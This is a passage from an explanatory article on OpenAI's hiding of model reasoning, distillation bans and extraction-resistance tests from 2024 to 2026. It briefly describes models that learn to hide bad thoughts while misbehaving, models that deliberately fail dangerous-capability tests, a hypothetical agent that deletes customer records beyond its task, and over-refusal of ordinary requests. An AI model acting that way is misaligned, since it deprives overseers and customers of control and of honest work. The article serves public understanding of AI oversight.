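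OpenAI gives safety as the reason for the ID check, citing unsafe use of its models in the announcement and "safe deployment" in the developer guide. These reasons explain restricting access to a powerful model better than restricting access to summaries, since OpenAI was showing similar summaries to free ChatGPT users without verifying their identity. Preventing distillation is a more convincing explanation. A script can collect thousands of summaries through the API, and limiting each person to one verification makes it harder to spread the work over many accounts.

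The requirement to give a legal name mainly burdens people who would rather not identify themselves. Thebes, who reported the "reasoning trace" warning under a pseudonym, would have to give OpenAI a legal name to study summaries through the API, or find someone else willing to study them.

Even verified developers did not always get a summary. Several participants in the thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* requested one from o3 or o4-mini and received an empty field. One said this happened often when the model used a tool. A later reply described the GPT-5 family as more reliable but said occasional empty summaries were still expected, even with GPT-5.2. A researcher counting how often summaries mention a hint would therefore have to exclude the blanks, which may not be random.

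### Raw chains of thought for selected evaluators

OpenAI says that several organizations that tested its models before release "received direct chain-of-thought access", which let them read the raw text. It gave other testers early versions of a model, or versions with fewer safety measures.

METR is the best-documented case. Its *Evaluation reports* lists work with OpenAI going back to o1-preview. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model released in November 2025, METR says it based its assessment partly on the model's reasoning traces, as it had for GPT-5 in August. It also relied on its own test results and on what OpenAI told it about the model's training. METR (2026) says OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought through the API, among other things.

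Outside researchers had lacked this with o1. If a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, the evaluator needs to know whether it couldn't do the task or chose not to. A chain of thought that contains a plan to fail would show that the model chose to, at least in that case, but the absence of such a plan is weaker evidence that it couldn't do the task.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the post. METR had also removed material from its public GPT-5 report, including "some longer reasoning trace extracts", according to Sato, who worked on the report. Sato said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. That may well be right, but other teams could not check METR's reading of the traces from the published extracts.

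OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about their safety practices, that Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had also assessed its models, and that outside assessors had received early versions of o3. OpenAI did not say which assessors could read the reasoning. Apollo probably could at some point, since it tests for scheming and would have the most use for it.

OpenAI let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, read the chains of thought of the internal models that monitor for misuse, so that the institute could find their weaknesses more quickly. OpenAI also switched off some of its enforcement while the institute was testing. The same arrangement would have helped an independent red-teamer a great deal in September 2024.

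### gpt-oss and its unrestricted chains of thought

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger has about 117 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and runs on a single high-end graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller has about 21 billion and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes, which many home computers have. OpenAI published both with a usage policy and under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets people use, change and redistribute them.

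OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* warns that once an open-weight model is public, the company can't add safeguards or revoke access to it. This also means that OpenAI can't end a researcher's project halfway through with a warning email.

Both models write their chain of thought in a channel called "analysis" and their reply in one called "final". An app for the public is supposed to show only the final channel, but anyone running the model can read both. OpenAI's API documentation also describes a field for raw reasoning text. In *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a developer who understood that OpenAI did not provide such text asked what the field was for and learned that it applied to gpt-oss.

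OpenAI put no "direct optimization pressure" on the chains of thought, to keep them useful for monitoring and research. It had already found that a model penalized for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and keep misbehaving.

Even without direct supervision of the reasoning, training that rewards good answers also shapes the reasoning that leads to them. OpenAI also used deliberative alignment to teach the gpt-oss models when to refuse, so safety training influenced their chains of thought. Researchers have to rely on OpenAI's account of the rest, because the released parameters do not record how the company scored each attempt.

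Still, outsiders can run the experiments on gpt-oss that they could not run on o1. For example, they can run all of Chua and Evans's test with the Stanford professor, including the last step of checking whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

A researcher can also change the reasoning. If gpt-oss writes that the train stood still for 25 minutes, the researcher can delete that line and let the model continue from there. If the answer becomes 3 hours 25 minutes, the line probably mattered. If it stays at 3 hours, the model either worked out the stop again or had not used the deleted line. Other teams can repeat the experiment on the same model and publish every chain of thought.

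A team could use gpt-oss to test OpenAI's main argument for hiding reasoning. They could retrain one copy with a penalty for suspicious thoughts, leave another unchanged, and compare what the two write when they misbehave.

What researchers learn this way does not necessarily apply to OpenAI's closed models. gpt-oss is a better stand-in for them than R1, because OpenAI trained it with techniques similar to those it used for o3, and the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, comes close to o4-mini on many benchmarks. But models with similar scores can behave differently. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions failed 83 percent of the time with gpt-oss-120b and 99 percent of the time with o4-mini. On a set of questions about people, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers 49 percent of the time and o4-mini 36 percent. The two models may also differ in how faithfully their chains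 of thought report a hint.

gpt-oss also reveals nothing about the summaries in ChatGPT, since it comes without the system that writes them. *What is reasoning*, a developer's blog post from August 2026, shows the problem. It describes in detail how gpt-oss handles its reasoning settings, but on what closed models do with their raw text, it can offer only that "presumably a simple model redacts and summarizes it".

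OpenAI was also willing to publish gpt-oss partly because the models were not dangerous enough to keep back. Before the release, it trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version did not reach the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI would be much less likely to release a model that crossed the threshold, so it has the most reason to keep closed the models whose reasoning most needs outside study.

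### What users could see in late 2026

By late November 2026, OpenAI's developer guide recommended GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work and still said that the company did not expose raw reasoning tokens. Developers got a token count and, if they asked, a summary of the reasoning.

The guide's sample summary shows how easily a reader could mistake a summary for the model's raw reasoning. Asked for the capital of France, the model answers in a single sentence. The summary is a first-person paragraph in which the model seems to consider adding "just a hint of that charm" to its reply before deciding to be brief. Readers without access to both texts can't tell how closely such summaries follow the raw reasoning.

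In March 2026, OpenAI also introduced GPT-5.4 Thinking, which can show ChatGPT users a plan before it finishes working so that they can correct its course. If the plan for the train question included subtracting the stop, a user who wanted the length of the whole journey could say so before the answer arrived. However, the plan cannot reveal mistakes that the model makes later.

| Who | Reasoning summary | Raw chain of thought |
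|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT user | yes | no |
| API developer without verification | not for some models | no |
| Verified API developer | on request, sometimes empty | no |
| METR, testing GPT-5.6 Sol | not needed | yes, under a nondisclosure agreement |
| Anyone running gpt-oss | none supplied | yes |

Unlike o1, some OpenAI models since GPT-5.6 can use their earlier reasoning in later turns. Developers who store the conversation themselves hold a copy of that reasoning, but OpenAI encrypts it, and its API drops the copy in certain situations to hinder distillation. These models may therefore have more of their reasoning available than o1 did when they explain an answer, but developers still can't check the explanation against that reasoning.

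There may also be less reasoning to read. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported in September 2026 that a technique behind Astra's improved performance causes the model to reveal less of its thinking.

OpenAI lets users ask for reasoning in an answer. One of the guide's sample prompts still tells the model to give its reasoning at the beginning and end of its reply, an instruction that a developer blamed for a rejection in December 2024. But the model responds with an explanation written for the user, like the summaries and the upfront plan. Users of the closed models got better substitutes for the raw chain of thought, while the rule against extracting it became explicit in November 2026.

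## Enforcement from 2025 to 2026

In September 2024, OpenAI emailed warnings to individual users about their prompts. By the summer of 2026, it was suspending thousands of accounts a week, sometimes whole networks at a time, for trying to copy its models. Individual customers also kept losing accounts, and those who complained publicly usually said the only reason OpenAI gave was the word "Distillation".

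### Rejected prompts and "Distillation" bans

Some users on OpenAI's developer forum came to treat reasoning as a forbidden subject. In the thread *The query as to why "o1mini" consistently responds with*, a user asked why the model kept rejecting their prompts. Another participant asked whether they were discussing "reasoning or thinking processes, which is not allowed". No written rule banned such discussions. In *Flagged for potentially violating our usage policy*, a participant blamed OpenAI's guarding of o1's reasoning for "lots of false positives" and complained that the company had not acknowledged the problem in a month.

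The clearest penalty of 2025 came from Microsoft. Powell, who posted the September violation notice, described the offense as chain-of-thought distillation and said that Microsoft had restricted the company's use of the model for 24 hours. The company had not changed its prompts recently. Microsoft advised removing phrases such as "explain your reasoning", so the cause may have been just old wording that a filter had started to flag.

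There seems to be no public case from 2025 or 2026 of OpenAI suspending someone just for asking a model about its reasoning. Customers did report suspensions for distillation. In early 2025, as DeepSeek rose to prominence, OpenAI and Microsoft were already banning accounts they suspected of it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually*.

The word "distillation" confused customers because OpenAI also offered distillation as a feature. A reply in the forum thread *Working hard to undersanding working of api, openai blocks your access* explained that customers could use GPT-4o's answers to train a smaller version of the same model on OpenAI's platform, but could not use OpenAI's outputs to build a separate, competing model.

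Four customers who described such bans on the forum in 2025 and 2026 all denied doing this. Yobelock, in *Account Banned for "Distillation*, described building a tool to rewrite marketing copy and running more than 100 automated tests on OpenAI's own evaluation platform. In *Account Deactivation*, dima7711 described an iPhone app that passed its users' messages to OpenAI's models, and reported losing a personal ChatGPT subscription along with the developer account. The company in *False "Distillation" claim on account with no response* said OpenAI also banned the account it opened after its first ban, citing "Recidivism". Tommy (2026), in *Account Deactivated for "Distillation*, reported using an account only for academic research, learning and everyday work.

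These accounts are one-sided, and someone who had been copying a model would also deny it. But two of them suggest how OpenAI could suspend an honest customer. An app's users can send whatever they like through its developer's account. The company that was banned twice had noticed $100 of unexplained usage a week before the first ban and replaced its access key, so a stranger may have been using the old one.

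None of the four mentioned asking about hidden reasoning. Like the people who received emails in 2024, they could only guess which requests had caused the trouble. dima7711 asked OpenAI for examples, or even approximate times, to find and block the responsible user. A reply to the suspension email produced an automatic message that OpenAI could not find the account. Yobelock had waited a month and a half for a clear answer when a member of OpenAI's staff apologized and moved the discussion to a private support ticket.

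### The July 2026 campaign

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation on a different scale. It defines adversarial distillation as the systematic, unauthorized use of a model's outputs or reasoning to build or improve a different model. It also defines protected reasoning, a term the usage policies don't explain, as the model's "internal record for working through a task".

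The earliest activity OpenAI observed dates from 1 July. The activity grew gradually until 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted the same pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign, the number of suspicious users had grown to more than 15,000. The operators had not broken OpenAI's encryption or gained direct access to stored conversations.

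The 16,000 requests were attempts, and the number that succeeded does not seem to be public. They averaged about four per user over two days, fewer than a curious subscriber might send in an evening. A system that judged each account separately and waited for repeated violations, as OpenAI described its enforcement in 2023, could easily have missed them. The evidence of a campaign was that thousands of accounts were making the same kind of request at the same time.

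OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, but was unsure whether all the activity was related. Johnson noted that OpenAI's post contained no technical evidence for the attribution, and OpenAI told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". This is a normal precaution, because explaining how it traced the accounts would help the next group avoid detection, but it means that outsiders can't verify the link to Moonshot themselves.

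OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its signup controls, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the bug the operators had used. It also told the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, because other companies' models had the same weakness. The fix probably mattered more than the bans, since the operators could presumably have obtained more accounts.

### Weekly suspensions and a test of the defenses

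On 20 November 2026, the day its new usage policies took effect, OpenAI published a longer report, *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The company had detected several distillation campaigns that year and was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, with a significant increase over the summer, according to Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 stressed in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI removed entire networks of linked accounts at once.

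These figures cover distillation in general, not just attempts to extract reasoning. They also count accounts, and one reseller might control thousands, so the figures are a poor guide to how many people OpenAI suspended.

Less than two weeks before the report, many users had complained on social media that their accounts had disappeared, in some cases without an email. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article from another Chinese technology outlet, 机器之心, lists the groups that seemed worst affected, including people who resold API credits, shared subscriptions or bought them in countries with lower prices. But some people said they had used ChatGPT only for themselves, and one said they had used the free version to read papers. Commentators suspected a crackdown on distillation, a clear-out before the new policies, or a new limit on paid accounts per device. OpenAI had not publicly commented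 on the suspensions when the article appeared, so they may have been unrelated to reasoning.

The November report also includes a test of how well OpenAI's models resist attempts to extract their protected reasoning. The most detailed account is in the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). OpenAI used six AI models as attackers, which knew only what an outside user could see and changed their approach depending on the replies. When they tried to extract reasoning from an earlier request, they succeeded on average 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with the defenses it had at release in September 2026, and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent.

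If these rates applied to 16,000 attempts like those of 24 and 25 July, about 8,640 would have succeeded against the older model and 32 against the newer one. But real attackers may be more or less skilled than the six models. OpenAI also changed both the model and its defenses between the two tests, so the improvement can't be credited to the defenses alone.

The first figure is arguably more surprising because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two years after the warning emails and several weeks after the July campaign, yet automated attackers could still extract its earlier reasoning more than half the time. Threatening users had evidently not removed the need to make the text hard to extract.

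OpenAI now trains the model to recognize and refuse attempts to extract reasoning, and uses classifiers to check inputs and outputs. It also looks for links between accounts, suspends those it judges to be working together, and shares clues with other AI companies. According to 新智元, the training material includes attacks reported by outside security researchers, so some of the research that OpenAI's rules restrict has also improved its defenses.

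### What exact reasoning taught another model

OpenAI also tested whether raw reasoning is worth protecting when users can already read summaries. It had an Astra-class model carry out programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, then trained two copies of a smaller "student" model, one on the exact reasoning traces and the other on the summaries that users would have seen. OpenAI then gave both students a small amount of reinforcement learning.

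Both students took two cybersecurity tests. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in exploiting known weaknesses in software such as web browsers. The scores below are percentages. The large budget let a student use about 520,000 reasoning tokens and the small one about 16,000, both by a weighted count.

| Test, stage and reasoning budget | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on exact traces |
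|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning, large | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, large | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning, large | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning, large | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, small | 18.0 | 13.6 |

With a large budget, the student trained on exact traces did better every time. OpenAI also concluded that even reasoning from harmless tasks could teach skills with harmful uses if someone collected enough of it, because the students had learned from permitted, defensive work and then improved at attacking software.

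With the small token budget, the student trained on summaries did better, possibly because exact traces teach a model to reason at length, which does not help if it runs out of tokens before it finishes. If so, someone building a cheap, fast model might gain little from the raw text.

Reinforcement learning also made a larger difference than the kind of training text. On SEC-bench Pro, it raised the score of the student trained on summaries from 1.5 to 30.6 percent, well above the 13.3 percent the other student had reached from exact traces alone. A company that can do its own reinforcement learning can therefore make up for much of what it loses without the raw text. OpenAI tested one student model and one training procedure, and says it will try others.

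Outside research gives less support for hiding the reasoning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) found that information available through current APIs could improve another model's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces could, once that model had further training. OpenAI found a gap of 8 to 10 points after such training. Both results could be right, because OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning and tested cybersecurity, where the details of a long attempt may matter more than elsewhere.

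### Whether the evidence supports the 2024 decision

When OpenAI gave competitive advantage as a reason for hiding o1's reasoning, it offered no evidence that rivals would copy the text or benefit from it. By late 2026 there was evidence of both, since thousands of accounts had tried to get the reasoning and OpenAI's experiment suggests that it would have been useful to whoever was behind them.

Anthropic had reported similar attempts in February. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, compared with about four requests per user at the peak of the July campaign. The figures aren't strictly comparable because OpenAI's covers two days and one kind of request. Anthropic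 said Moonshot later tried to obtain Claude's reasoning traces in particular.

Anthropic explained its attributions more fully than OpenAI did. It said, for example, that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's published product plans. It did not release the underlying data. Anthropic's account makes OpenAI's claim about Moonshot more believable, but it doesn't connect Moonshot to the events of July.

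In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say the companies' tactics included extracting chains of thought, and that DeepSeek's organized campaign had begun by late 2024. If that is right, OpenAI had good reason to worry about copying when it released o1.

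The advisory is weaker on the details. It says DeepSeek copied from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, but the list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, months after R1. Its list for Moonshot includes OpenAI's freely licensed gpt-oss-20b. Neither list includes o1, the model whose reasoning OpenAI was protecting in September 2024.

The evidence supports the competitive reason for hiding reasoning in general, but only in hindsight and mostly for later models. It doesn't show that hiding o1's reasoning held competitors back for long. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after o1-preview. It might have released R1 sooner if it could have trained on o1's raw chains of thought, but there is no way to check.

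OpenAI also changed its emphasis, arguing mainly in 2026 that a copied model can have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same argument in *Adversarial Distillation*, but says it does not want to discourage legitimate uses. The commercial and safety arguments are compatible, since a rival that copies a model's hacking skills gains a product that is both better and more dangerous. Both arguments also benefit OpenAI, which used the November report to call for sanctions on foreign companies that extract capabilities and for tighter export controls on chips.

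Others regard distillation as a less serious offense. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls it a standard industry technique and says that using closed models for it has always been a gray area. It mentions that Elon Musk's xAI turned out to have been distilling from OpenAI. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk about this at a trial, he replied that AI companies generally distill. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a US Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic regarded the campaigns they had detected as breaches of contract under their terms of service. But if American companies distill too, OpenAI has a stronger commercial reason to hide o1's reasoning, because it has more competitors to worry about.

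### A single curious user

None of this does much to justify warning someone who asks o1 once how it reached an answer, because the danger OpenAI describes comes from collecting reasoning in bulk.

Anthropic gives an example of a typical prompt from a distillation campaign, a request for data analysis with "complete and transparent reasoning". It says the prompt may look harmless on its own but becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A bank employee who sends the same prompt once should get the analysis.

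OpenAI could argue that it can't ignore an account just because it sends few requests, since the July campaign sent only a few per user. That is a good reason to examine and refuse such requests, but a weaker reason to threaten someone with no connection to a network of accounts. If GPT-6.2 Astra's defenses work as well as OpenAI's test suggests, the model will nearly always refuse, and a warning email adds little protection. OpenAI had no such defenses to point to in September 2024, which makes the emails it sent then easier to understand. Even then, it could have sent them only to people who kept trying after several refusals.

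OpenAI says it trains its newer models to keep answering ordinary requests for explanations. That is the right goal, but 日本時事新聞 notes that the November report gives no figure for how often the defenses block legitimate requests. An extraction rate of 0.2 percent means little on its own, because a model that refused every question containing the word "reasoning" would also score well.

In October, Anthropic described new defenses in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) and estimated from early evidence that they had reduced the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. It put the rate of wrongly blocked requests at under 0.1 percent. For a company whose software sends 10,000 requests a day, that could still mean up to ten wrongly blocked requests daily, and Anthropic acknowledged that it charges for requests it blocks.

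A wrongly suspended account is worse than a blocked request, and neither company seems to have published how often it wrongly suspends accounts. If OpenAI suspended 10,000 accounts in a week and was right about 99 percent of them, it would still have suspended 100 by mistake. Some of those people would get their accounts back. 机器之心 mentions a security researcher whom OpenAI suspended for "Cyber Abuse" after some reverse engineering. OpenAI restored the account 11 days later with an apology, saying that it had never banned reverse engineering. It presumably meant using its models to reverse engineer other software, because its terms forbid reverse engineering the models themselves.

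Shutting down a whole network to stop distillation can also cut off innocent customers. Anthropic found one reseller that had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers to avoid detection. Some of those customers may have known only that they were buying cheap access to Claude.

The US agencies also advise AI companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the collected data is less valuable. A suspended user knows about the suspension and can appeal, but altered responses would be hard to notice, and a researcher whom a filter mistook for a distiller might publish results based on them. OpenAI's reported defenses do not include this measure. Anthropic said in February that it was developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers,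 but did not explain how it would distinguish distillers from customers in doubtful cases.

### Customers who need to supervise agents

Hidden reasoning is a bigger problem for some customers in 2026 than it was in 2024, because models increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks and take actions with little supervision. Three days after the November report, the software developer O'Shei (2026) objected in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that users pay for reasoning tokens and need them to trace what their agents are doing. He accepted that a chain of thought is not completely reliable, but wrote that it is often the first sign that something is going wrong. Without it, an agent that has stopped following its instructions can run for longer before anyone notices.

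Suppose a company asks an agent to delete old test files. Its raw chain of thought might show that it can't tell some of the test files from customer records and decides to delete them all. A supervisor who sees only the summary "cleaning up unused files" has no reason to step in.

OpenAI's experiment provides the best reply. If exact traces from harmless work can teach another model to attack software, a customer's good intentions don't make it safe to hand over large numbers of them. A company supervising agents and a company trying to copy the model would both want complete traces from thousands of long tasks. OpenAI could add that a summary will often reveal the problem, and that the customer can require the agent to ask permission before deleting anything.

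Requiring permission is sensible whether or not the reasoning is visible. But it works only for actions the customer has thought to list in advance, and O’Shei is concerned about agents that do something nobody expected. As a compromise, OpenAI could monitor the raw text for the customer and send an alert when the agent seems to be departing from its instructions. The customer would get the warning without receiving text that could train a competitor's model, although it would have to trust OpenAI's monitor.

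The new defenses also make agents more expensive to run. Developers often shorten long conversations by summarizing earlier messages or trimming tool results. According to 日本時事新聞, when software makes such a change, OpenAI's API discards the reasoning that came after the edited part. The model then has to think again, which takes more time and tokens and can make the answer worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to the history without rewriting it, and offers its own compression tool, which preserves the later reasoning. Because of distillers, customers have to redesign their software to avoid most of the extra cost.
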